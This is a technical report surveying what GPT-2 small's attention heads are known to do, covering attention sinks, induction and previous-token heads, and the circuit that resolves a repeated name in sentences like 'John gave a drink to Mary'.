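# The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small: what each is known to do, and on what evidence

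## GPT-2 small, its 144 attention heads and what counts as a known role

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four language models that OpenAI trained on about 8 million web documents and published in 2019 (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. The heads in a layer work in parallel and carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They are followed by a feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each token position separately. Researchers usually name a head by its layer and number, both counted from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10.

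The model keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each token position, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers. The model can take in up to 1,024 tokens and chooses the next token from a vocabulary of 50,257. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million parameters, while *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026), which used the public copy of the weights, reports 124 million. About 28 million parameters are in the heads and about twice as many are in the MLPs, so a complete account of all 144 heads would still leave most of the model undescribed.

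Researchers began to survey the heads within months of the release. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) ran GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia and measured which parts of speech each head attends to, how far back it attends and how closely its attention follows the sentence's grammar. For 13 of 16 part-of-speech tags, at least one head gave the tag more than double the average share of attention. Some heads were very specialised. For example, L11H2 attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Amman, Jordan". Vig and Belinkov also noted that most heads captured several types of pattern.

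*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described a larger aim of reverse-engineering language models, much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code, in the hope of explaining safety problems and anticipating new ones. A partial list of what the heads do is much less useful for this than a full one, because the unexplained heads could produce unexpected behaviour.

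### What one head computes

Write $x_i$ for the 768 numbers at position $i$ when they reach the head (the layer first rescales them, a step called layer normalisation). The head multiplies them by three learned matrices of 64 by 768 and adds three learned constant vectors, or biases:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j + b_K, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j + b_V$$

The query $q_i$ belongs to the position that is reading. The key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ belong to a position that it might read from, which can be $i$ itself or any earlier one. The head scores each such pair by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of 64:

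$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{8}$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Scores of 4, 2 and 1, for instance, become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The full grid of these weights is the head's attention pattern. Finally the head averages the values with those weights and multiplies by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, which brings the result back to 768 numbers:

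$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that, biases aside, the four matrices act only in two pairs. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines the attention scores and so where the head reads from. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes given what it reads. One can study each on its own, because if the attention patterns on a text are recorded and held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

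The split also limits what a head can do. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend back to "keep" and raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because where it reads cannot depend on what it will write.

### How a head affects the rest of the model

The residual stream at each position is a running sum that starts as the token's embedding plus an embedding of its position. Each head and MLP adds its output to this sum rather than replacing it. What L4H11 adds in layer 4, for example, stays available to layers 5 to 11 unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

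Because all heads read from this one sum, an earlier head can change what a later head does by affecting the later head's keys, queries or values. Elhage and colleagues call this composition.

- Through the keys (K-composition): L4H11 attends to the previous token and leaves a trace of it at the current position. A later head can look for that trace, and so find the word that followed the last time the current word came up. Heads that do this are induction heads.
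- Through the queries (Q-composition): Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Four heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, alter the queries of the later heads that fetch the name, and so turn their attention away from "John".
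- Through the values (V-composition): those same four heads attend to the second "John" and pick up what earlier heads wrote there about the position of the first one.

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate composition from the weights alone. Take the earlier head's OV matrix $W$ and the matrix $W'$ with which the later head reads (its OV matrix for values, its QK matrix, suitably transposed, for keys or queries), and compute

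$$\frac{\lVert W'W \rVert_F}{\lVert W' \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few directions with large weights can dominate this score. Their own measure ignores magnitude and asks only how far the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to overlaps with the one another head reads from. In GPT-2 small it gives high scores to L4H11 and L5H6, two previous-token heads, as feeders of the induction heads' keys. Either score shows that one head is well placed to feed another. It takes an intervention on actual text to show that it does.

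A head can also affect the prediction directly. The model computes each candidate token's final score, its logit, by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token. Since the stream is a sum that includes each head's output, direct logit attribution measures a head's contribution by taking the dot product of its output with the same vector. If L9H9's output at "to" has a large positive dot product with the vector for "Mary", the head directly raises the logit for "Mary". The measure is approximate because a final layer normalisation rescales the stream before the dot product, and it leaves out the head's effects through later layers.

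Ablation also measures those indirect effects. The experimenter replaces a head's output with something uninformative (zeros, its average output, or its output on another text) and measures what changes. In the sentence above, one could replace L9H9's output with its average over similar sentences about other people and measure how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks.

### Heads that rest on the first token

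Much of the attention in GPT-2 small goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of all attention went there on average, and over 97% for some heads. They called this null attention and excluded it from their analysis because it seemed to occur when nothing else in the sentence was more relevant. Ran-Milo and colleagues used 300 inputs of English, mathematics and code, and measured attention to the first token from tokens in the second half of each input. The average weight was 0.563 over layers 3 to 10 (4 to 11 in their paper, counting from one).

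Attention to the first token does very little. The length of a weighted average of vectors cannot exceed the same weighted average of their lengths, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this bound to argue that attending to tokens with short value vectors is close to a "no-op". *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values tend to be much smaller than those of other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value as zero, so the total weight on all other tokens scales the head's output. These results concern language models in general, but GPT-2 small's structure gives a further reason. Its first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same whatever text follows. A head that attends only to the first token therefore outputs no information about the rest of the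 text, even if the value vector is long.

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the cause in this model to the biases. The dot product of query and key expands into four terms, one of which, $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$, depends only on the position being read. This term is very large at the first position because the position embedding, once the first MLP has processed it, has a few huge entries that line up with the heads' query biases. Setting all the query biases to zero cut the average weight from 0.563 to 0.251. Replacing the first position's position embedding with the second's cut it to 0.017, while blanking out the first token's token embedding left it at 0.561. An analysis of the QK matrix that omits the biases will therefore miss a main reason why these heads attend where they do.

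A head whose average attention to the first token is high can still have an important role. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads as attending to the first token when the current token has not occurred before, and as copying when it has. Such a head does little at most positions but matters a lot at a few. Because attention patterns can mislead, they multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to, which shows how much information the head moves from each position.

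### Four things "known role" can mean

When a paper says that a head's role is known, it may be claiming any of the following.

- Where the head attends: L4H11 attends to the previous token. The evidence is the attention pattern over some set of texts.
- What the head writes: L9H9 copies the names it attends to. The evidence is the OV matrix or direct logit attribution.
- What the head does for one task: L8H10 helps the model pick "Mary" over "John". The evidence is an intervention on sentences built for that task.
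- What the head does over ordinary text: without it, the model predicts running text worse by some amount, or worse in some particular way. The evidence is ablation on a broad sample.

None of these can be inferred from the others. For example, where a head attends doesn't show what it writes. On the sentences about Mary and John, L9H9 and L10H7 both attend to the earlier names, so their attention maps give little reason to distinguish them. But L10H7 writes in the opposite direction and lowers the score of the name it attends to. Wang and colleagues tested this with a copy score, which measures how often a name passed through a head's OV matrix is among the five tokens the result favours most. L9H9 and two similar heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L10H7 and the similar head L11H10 scored 98% when the sign of the matrix was flipped.

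Even a correct claim about where a head attends can be explained wrongly. L4H11 attends to the previous token, and Vig and Belinkov found that its attention varies less with the content of the sentence than that of any other head. Its attention also agrees best with grammatical relations, with 42% of it connecting grammatically related words. This could be mistaken for sensitivity to syntax, but neighbouring tokens in their texts are grammatically related equally often.

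What a head can write in general also doesn't determine what it contributes to a particular task. Induction heads are known for copying the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. But Wang and colleagues found that in the Mary and John sentences, later heads use the output of the induction heads, and of the heads that detect repeated tokens, to locate the first "John". Substituting outputs from sentences with altered positions did at least 88% as much damage as disrupting the four heads that read these outputs. Substituting outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position did less than 8% as much.

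A head's effect on one task is weak evidence of what it does on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, and a head may mostly do something that those templates never require. A head may also matter even if ablating it has no effect. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of the heads that normally fetch the name, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. This self-repair means that ablation can badly underestimate what a head was doing.

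A measurement over ordinary text has the opposite weakness, since averaging hides rare effects. If a head lowers the loss by a full unit, but only on one token in ten thousand, ablating it raises the average loss by 0.0001, which is easy to mistake for no effect. A large change shows that the head matters but not what it does.

This report treats a head's role as established when someone has tested a description of what the head does by experiment, beyond reading examples, on a stated kind of text. For L10H10, Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences by the strongest attention weight in each, read the top ones, and saw the head attending from half-written acronyms back to the phrases they abbreviate. On this evidence alone, that description is a good hypothesis but not an established role.

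## Attention-pattern scores: previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads

For a few simple roles, a quick test is stricter than reading a head's top examples. It uses a text in which we know exactly where a head with that role should attend, and measures how much of the head's attention goes there. The text is usually a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. Random tokens have no grammar or topic, so a head that keeps attending to one particular place must be using either position or the repetition.

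### Three scores on a repeated sequence

Let the string have $n$ tokens, so that the doubled sequence has $2n$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$. For a position $i$ in the second copy, the same token stood at $i-n$ the first time, and the token that followed it stood at $i-n+1$. Three averages then pick out three kinds of head:

$$S_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{2n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

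$$S_{\text{dup}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n}$$

$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n-1} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

The first is the previous-token score, the second is the duplicate-token score, and the third is the induction score in the form given in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026).

In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, where $n$ is 5, the second B is at position 7. From there, a previous-token head attends to the A at position 6, a duplicate-token head attends to the first B at position 2, and an induction head attends to the C at position 3, which followed the first B. If a head reading the second A, B, C and D gave weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 to the token that followed the earlier copy of each, its induction score would be the average, 0.8.

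A head with no preference for the predicted position scores close to zero. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which tested eight small open models this way, the chance level for induction was about 0.011. A head can score near 1 only by putting nearly all its attention on the predicted position nearly every time. A middling score is ambiguous, because a head that scores 0.4 may give the predicted position 40% of its attention throughout, or all of its attention 40% of the time and none otherwise.

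### How an induction head finds its token

A single head can produce the first two patterns, because position embeddings are enough to pick out the previous position and token embeddings are enough to recognise a repeated token. Induction also needs an earlier layer. Before any head has run, the vector at the first C holds only the embeddings of C and of position 3, neither of which contains information about B, so the second B has nothing to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the task takes two attention layers.

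The help comes through K-composition, in four steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 3 attends to position 2 and adds a trace of B to the residual stream at position 3.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key for position 3 from a vector that now contains both C and the trace of B.
3. At position 7 the current token is B, and the induction head's query has a large dot product with any key that carries a trace of B. Its attention goes to position 3.
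4. Its OV matrix copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of C.

The algebra is short if one leaves out layer normalisation, biases and MLPs. Suppose the earlier head attends entirely to the previous token. It then adds $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$ to the stream at position $j$, and the induction head's score for reading position $j$ from position $i$ gains the term

$$\frac{1}{8}\; x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

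This term depends on the token at $i$ and the token before $j$. The pair of heads performs induction if the product of the two matrices gives a large number when those tokens match and a small one otherwise. For $i=7$ and $j=3$, both tokens are B. For $i=7$ and $j=4$, they are B and C, so the D at position 4 gets little attention.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues tested the link on their sentences about Mary and John. They replaced one earlier head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, let the change reach only the keys of the induction heads, and measured how much the right name's lead shrank. Replacing the output of L4H11 or L2H2, which both attend mainly to the previous token, shrank it most. For L4H11, the weight overlap described earlier also supports the link. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had described a second route in GPT-2, through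 the queries. Wang and colleagues tested this route with the same method and found no significant effect, but their sentences repeat only one word and may not need it.

The two-head account of induction comes from two-layer models without MLPs, where it is sufficient. In larger models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the principle still holds but the mechanism is more complex. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an MLP, so L4H11 and L2H2 are probably not the only heads that supply its induction heads with previous-token information.

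### Which heads belong to each class

Two lists of these heads in GPT-2 small are in use. Wang and colleagues started from a task, traced which heads affected the answer, and named those heads from their attention patterns. They then validated the induction mechanism by running the model on 100 random tokens and a copy of them. Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed the scores in 2026 on 128 doubled sequences of 100 tokens, drawn from the first 20,000 in the vocabulary because later tokens tend to be rare.

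| Class | Wang and colleagues | Yamagiwa and colleagues, with their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | L0H5 (0.703), L3H0 (0.660), L0H1 (0.133) |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L2H9, L4H11 | L4H11 (0.988), L3H7 (0.533), L6H8 (0.490), L2H2 (0.485), L5H6 (0.422), L3H2 (0.408), L2H9 (0.362), L3H8 (0.344), L2H5 (0.339), L3H6 (0.330) |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | L5H1 (0.936), L5H5 (0.927), L6H9 (0.925), L7H10 (0.914), L7H2 (0.849), L5H0 (0.425) |

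The first disagreement is over L0H10, which Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced with L0H5. L0H5 has the highest duplicate-token score in the model, while L0H10 is outside the top ten, where the lowest score is 0.023. They point out that the 2022 scores already showed this. Wang and colleagues had included L0H10 because it affected the answer on their sentences, and they called it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it also gave some attention to the words in between. On ordinary web text, they saw it attend to duplicates a short way back. Every duplicate in the doubled sequence is exactly 100 tokens back, so a short-range head can hardly score at all. The new list therefore shows only that L0H10 doesn't detect duplicates at that distance, and it may well detect repeated names within a sentence.

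L0H1 kept its place with a score of 0.133, far below 0.703 and 0.660. Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how much each head attends from a token to itself, averaged over the whole sequence, and their results help to explain the low score. L0H1 averages 0.918, so even if every token attended only to itself in the first half, self-attention must have averaged at least 0.84 in the second. An earlier copy 100 tokens back therefore barely reduces it. L0H5 gives 0.703 of its attention to the earlier copy, which leaves at most 0.297 for the token itself in the second half. Since its self-attention averages 0.639 overall, it must have averaged at least 0.98 in the first half. This is what one would expect of a head that attends to any token identical to the current one, because when there is no earlier copy, the only such token is the current one.

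The 2022 list of previous-token heads has three heads and the list by Yamagiwa and colleagues has ten, almost entirely because the two lists use different rules for admission. Yamagiwa and colleagues kept the 2022 labels and added every unlabelled head among the ten highest scores. L4H11 scores 0.988, far above the rest. The scores after it fall from 0.533 to 0.330 in steps of less than 0.07, and nothing marks tenth place as a natural cutoff. The label "previous-token head" describes L4H11 well on random tokens, but it accounts for only a third of L3H6's attention.

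Five heads have induction scores of 0.849 or more, and the next highest score is 0.474. A cutoff between those two scores would give five induction heads, but the top-ten rule extends to the heads ranked sixth to tenth, which are L10H1, L9H9, L9H6, L5H0 and L10H7. All of these except L5H0 already had labels from the Mary and John task as heads that copy or suppress names. L5H0 therefore became the sixth induction head with a score of 0.425, while L9H9 did not get that label despite scoring 0.458.

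A fixed threshold would not settle things either. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3% of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B, a much larger model from Meta, score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98. The same threshold applied to GPT-2 small would admit at least ten heads, or 7%, including all four of the name heads. (The random sequences were not the same in the two studies, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.)

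L5H8 and L5H9 were on the 2022 list but now belong to neither class. Wang and colleagues found them late, through a small effect on the keys of the four heads that turn attention away from "John". At the second "John", L5H8 attends most to the start of the text and second most to the token after the first "John", though with a weight below 0.1 on that token. L5H9 also attends to that token, and to tokens before the first "John". Neither head reaches the top ten on random tokens. They may contribute to the task, but "induction head" describes them badly.

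### L5H1 needs a longer match than L5H5

L5H1 has the highest induction score in the model, but Wang and colleagues did not list it. The doubled-sequence test doesn't explain the omission, because L5H1 and L5H5 score nearly the same on it (0.936 and 0.927). In the second copy, the match with the first copy is one token long at the first position and ten tokens long by the tenth. A head that requires a long match will therefore score about as well on this test as one that needs only the current token to match.

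Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) distinguished the two heads in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Features from a sparse autoencoder suggested that L5H1 responds to longer repeats, and they then ran two tests without the autoencoder.

The first test used sets of random tokens in which the repeated stretch before the predicted token had a fixed length, and measured the induction score for each length. L5H1 scored less than 0.3 with one matching token and over 0.7 with two or more. L5H5 already scored 0.7 with one matching token, and its score rose somewhat with more.

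The second test used passages of real text, of the kind the model was trained on, in which at least two tokens repeat, as in A B C … A B. The induction pattern here is attention from the second B to C. When the second A was replaced with a random token, so that only B still matched, L5H1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05. L5H5's was still 0.43.

Together these tests are good evidence that L5H1 does induction on long matches and L5H5 does it on both long and short ones. The second test is stronger because it changes only one token in natural passages. It also plausibly explains why the 2022 list omits L5H1, the model's top-scoring induction head. In the templates that Wang and colleagues used, the two occurrences of "John" always follow different words, so the match is one token long and L5H1 has little to respond to.

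The simple circuit described two sections ago cannot explain L5H1, because it leaves the same trace of B at the first C whatever token came before B. To require both A and B, the head would also need a trace of A at the first C, and another at the second B to match it with. Two previous-token heads in a row could supply the first of these: L2H2 might leave a trace of A at B, and L4H11 might carry it on to C. This is a conjecture, since the experiments on L5H1 tested its behaviour and not its inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier found long-match induction in a two-layer model without MLPs, where both induction heads did it. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found that the induction heads divide the work.

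### What the scores leave out

The 2022 definition requires an induction head to match the earlier context and copy the token found there, but the attention pattern shows only the matching. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* argues for using the matching score alone because heads with high copying scores are often less relevant. The matching score may be enough for heads near 0.9, but it isn't for lower-scoring heads. L10H7 has an induction score of 0.367, so a threshold of 0.3 would group it with L5H5, although L10H7 suppresses names in the Mary and John sentences.

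Tests on random tokens also miss what a head does with real language. Even for the role being tested, a head can score much lower on real text. For example, L5H1 scores 0.936 on the doubled sequence and 0.55 on natural passages that seem well suited to it. A head may also have other roles that random tokens never trigger. The best example comes from another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool built at Anthropic for browsing a head's attention over a broad sample of text. They used it to study a head that earlier work there had found helps to measure the width of a line of text. A test built for line widths would have missed that, on ordinary text, the same head also attends between the two pieces of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and between the pieces of long words. When they varied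 the year in a fixed sentence, they found, unexpectedly, that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

The score also cannot show whether a head would match two tokens that are merely alike, because every repeat in the doubled sequence is exact. Luger and colleagues computed their induction score on ordinary text, but it too counts only exact repeats, and they note that it does not track what they call fuzzy induction. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the early-layer induction heads mostly copy literally, while heads in the middle layers match more loosely. One head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. Others match a word with its translation or its opposite, the first item of one list with the first item of another, or "aunt" with "uncle".

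They then broke the rhyme head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The largest contribution came from a query-side feature for a certain vowel sound at the end of a line, paired with a key-side feature for a line break after that sound. A literal induction head has the same structure, with a particular token in place of the sound. The head attended to a line break and raised the probability of a line break, so its OV matrix copied as in any induction head. Only its QK matrix was looser, matching by sound instead of by exact token.

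This finding is about Claude Haiku 3.5 and would need to be tested in GPT-2 small before being applied there. The word "fuzzy" can cause confusion because Wang and colleagues also used it for L5H8 and L5H9, but they meant that the heads' attention was spread over several tokens. They did not claim that the heads match words by sound or meaning.

### How much induction heads matter

Interest in these heads comes largely from the 2022 paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which argued that induction heads are a main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input. The evidence was good in small models without MLPs. Ablating the induction heads reduced in-context learning, and the heads appeared abruptly in training at the same time as the ability improved. However, the paper's in-context learning score compares how well a model predicts late and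 early tokens, and ablating most other heads raised it. The paper suggested that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or context, so context helps more when the model's general knowledge is damaged. A change in the score is therefore hard to attribute to one head.

Work since 2025 has narrowed the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a few worked examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. The two sets overlapped little, and ablation showed that the function-vector heads are the ones that drive in-context learning. Function-vector heads sit slightly deeper in the network. The two types are not fully distinct, since function-vector heads also have fairly high induction scores and vice versa.

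Part of the dispute depends on the measure used. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks specified by examples more than ablating induction heads did. On running text, the effect on loss varied with position. After the first few tokens, ablating function-vector heads did more damage early in the text, but that damage then levelled off. The damage from ablating induction heads kept growing, and in the latter two models it eventually became larger. This fits how induction works, since longer text contains more repeats to exploit. The paper also warns that a high matching score does not by itself show that a head is important.

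*Reading Without a Reader* tested induction heads more directly by zero-ablating the top one in each of its eight models and comparing the effect on a synthetic copying task with that of ablating each of 24 random heads. The top head mattered significantly more than the random ones in OPT-125M and two of the Pythia models. In the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant, even though the matching scores were high in every model. The MLP in the same layer often mattered as much as the head or more (in the smallest Pythia model, 2.16 for the MLP against 1.41 for the head, on the same scale).

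GPT-2 small has five heads that score above 0.84, so removing only the top one leaves four others that attend to nearly the same place on repeated random text. If this has no effect, it could mean that the other four compensate for the missing head, or that none of the five does much for copying. Removing all five together would distinguish these explanations.

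## Interventions on one task: the heads that resolve a repeated name

An attention score does not show whether the model uses what a head reads. Wang and colleagues tested this by intervening on heads as the model processed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and assigned roles to 26 heads. Several of the labels in the previous section come from this work.

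They used each of their 15 templates with the two names in either order, and filled them from 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Every filler word is one token long, so positions match from one sentence to the next. Over 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time and gave it a probability of 49% on average. The main measure was the gap between the two names' logits:

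$$D = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The gap averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". It shows small contributions that accuracy would miss, because accuracy is already close to 100%. It does not show the effect of anything that raises both names equally, such as a head that leads the model to expect a name without favoring either one.

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does roughly this, with different heads handling different steps.

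### Path patching

Ablation can show that the model needs L7H9, but not which later components use its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out, and also used it to link L4H11 and L2H2 to the induction heads. The experimenter copies one head's output from an altered sentence, lets the change travel along a single path, and measures how much $D$ changes. The altered sentence keeps the template but replaces the original names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to".

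Suppose the question is whether L7H9 affects $D$ by changing the query of L9H9 at "to".

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, holding every head at its saved output except L7H9, which gets its output from the altered sentence. The MLPs and layer normalisations recompute as usual.
3. From this run, save the query that L9H9 would now compute. Because all the other heads stay fixed, any change in the query comes from what L7H9 wrote.
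4. Run the original sentence a last time, giving L9H9 the saved query and letting everything after it recompute. The change in $D$ measures how much this route matters.

Doing this for every earlier head shows which ones feed that query. To measure a head's direct effect on the prediction, the experimenter uses the final residual stream as the receiver instead of a query. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

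Because the MLPs are recomputed in step 2, a route that counts as direct may run through an MLP. A head that writes the same output for both sentences will show no effect, even if the model depends on it heavily.

Wang and colleagues also used the altered sentences, which contain three different names, for mean ablation. They replaced a head's output with its average over altered sentences from the same template. Replacing the output with zeros gave noisy results, and averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, because every original sentence repeats one.

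### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads. The table covers the sentence in which "John" comes first and lists their seven classes of heads in the order the model computes them.

| Class | Heads | Reads at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | leaves a trace of "John" there |
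| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | the second "John" | the first "John" | signals that the name repeats, and where |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" | the second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
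| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | "to" | varies | raises the gap when the name movers are missing |

The 26 heads include only two previous-token heads, leaving out L2H9, which appeared in the earlier table. Counted as pairs of a head and a token position, the 26 make up 1.1% of all such pairs in the model.

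The computation starts at the second "John", where L0H1 and L3H0 attend to the first "John", and L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the word after that first "John". These four had the largest effect on $D$ among the heads that supply the S-inhibition heads' values. The other three heads in the two classes were identified later, through the S-inhibition heads' keys. L0H1 and L3H0 also affect those keys, but in the opposite direction, so each head's effects through the keys and the values partly cancel.

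The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, here "John") then carry the information to the word "to", where the model makes its prediction. On average they give 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". Wang and colleagues patched the route from all four S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries at once. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so their preference for "Mary" depends on the S-inhibition heads.

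What the S-inhibition heads write could be the name itself ("avoid John") or its place ("avoid the first name"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, the place or both had changed. Altering only the name to a random one reduced the gap from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting only the place took it to −0.99, so that "John" won. Inverting both took it to −3.16. A simple sum fits the six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original gap:

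$$D \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is inverted, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is original, random or inverted. The position of the repeated name therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself.

At "to", the three name movers give "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention and copy what they read. Over 500 sentences, a name mover's attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much it wrote in the direction of that name. This correlation and the copy scores reported earlier test both what the heads read and what they write.

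L10H7 and L11H10 write with the opposite sign, so path patching their direct route to the logits raised $D$ instead of lowering it. Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. On ordinary text, L10H7 suppresses repeated predictions more generally, which a later section covers.

### Backup name movers

To learn why ablating all three name movers has so little effect, Wang and colleagues ablated them and searched again for heads that directly affect the logits. Part of the compensation came from the negative name movers, which pushed less hard against "Mary". One of them, L10H7, began to push in favour of it. The rest came from heads whose effect had been slight before. The eight backup name movers are the heads whose effect exceeded 2% of the gap and that had no other label, a cutoff that Wang and colleagues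 call arbitrary.

The eight backup heads do not all behave alike. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend about equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 attends mostly to the first "John" and favours that name, while L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing heads, but they did not test this. The section on ablation discusses whether such self-repair occurs more widely.

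The name "backup" is doubtful for two of the eight heads, L9H0 and L9H7. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies self-repair in this circuit by swapping the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 at seven strengths, with 300 pairs of sentences at each. It excludes L9H0 and L9H7 because they are in the same layer as the swapped heads, so the swap cannot affect them. The same objection applies to the original experiment. The third name mover, L10H0, comes a layer later, so L9H0 and L9H7 write exactly the same vectors whether or not the three name movers are there. Their effect on the logits can change only through the later MLPs and the final layer normalisation. They are better described as heads that already made small contributions before the ablation.

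### What the place signal encodes

Wang and colleagues did not establish how the model encodes "place". Lengthening the start of the sentence hardly changed the gap (3.57 against 3.56), which ruled out absolute position. They expected the signal to be the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

Kissane and colleagues reached a different answer by training a sparse autoencoder on the output of the attention heads in layer 5 and deleting its features one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features were active there on at least one sentence, but only three lowered the gap by more than 0.2 on average when deleted. All three respond to repeated tokens, but they differ in whether the earlier copy came before "and", as in "John and Mary … John", or after it, as in "Mary and John … John".

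Kissane and colleagues tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. They reported the results on a scale where 0% is the gap with those outputs set to zero and 100% is the normal gap.

- One set of sentences had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. All that stayed the same was whether the repeated name had stood before or after "and". The gap kept 93% of its size.
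- Another set changed nothing but "and", which became "alongside". The gap kept only 43%.

The 93% result counts against distance, because the extra text changed the distance between the two occurrences. The 43% result counts against a general signal for "first name" or "second name", because the order of the names did not change. Five other replacements for "and" gave between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"), so the signal can be partial, and a word that works like "and" may preserve some of it.

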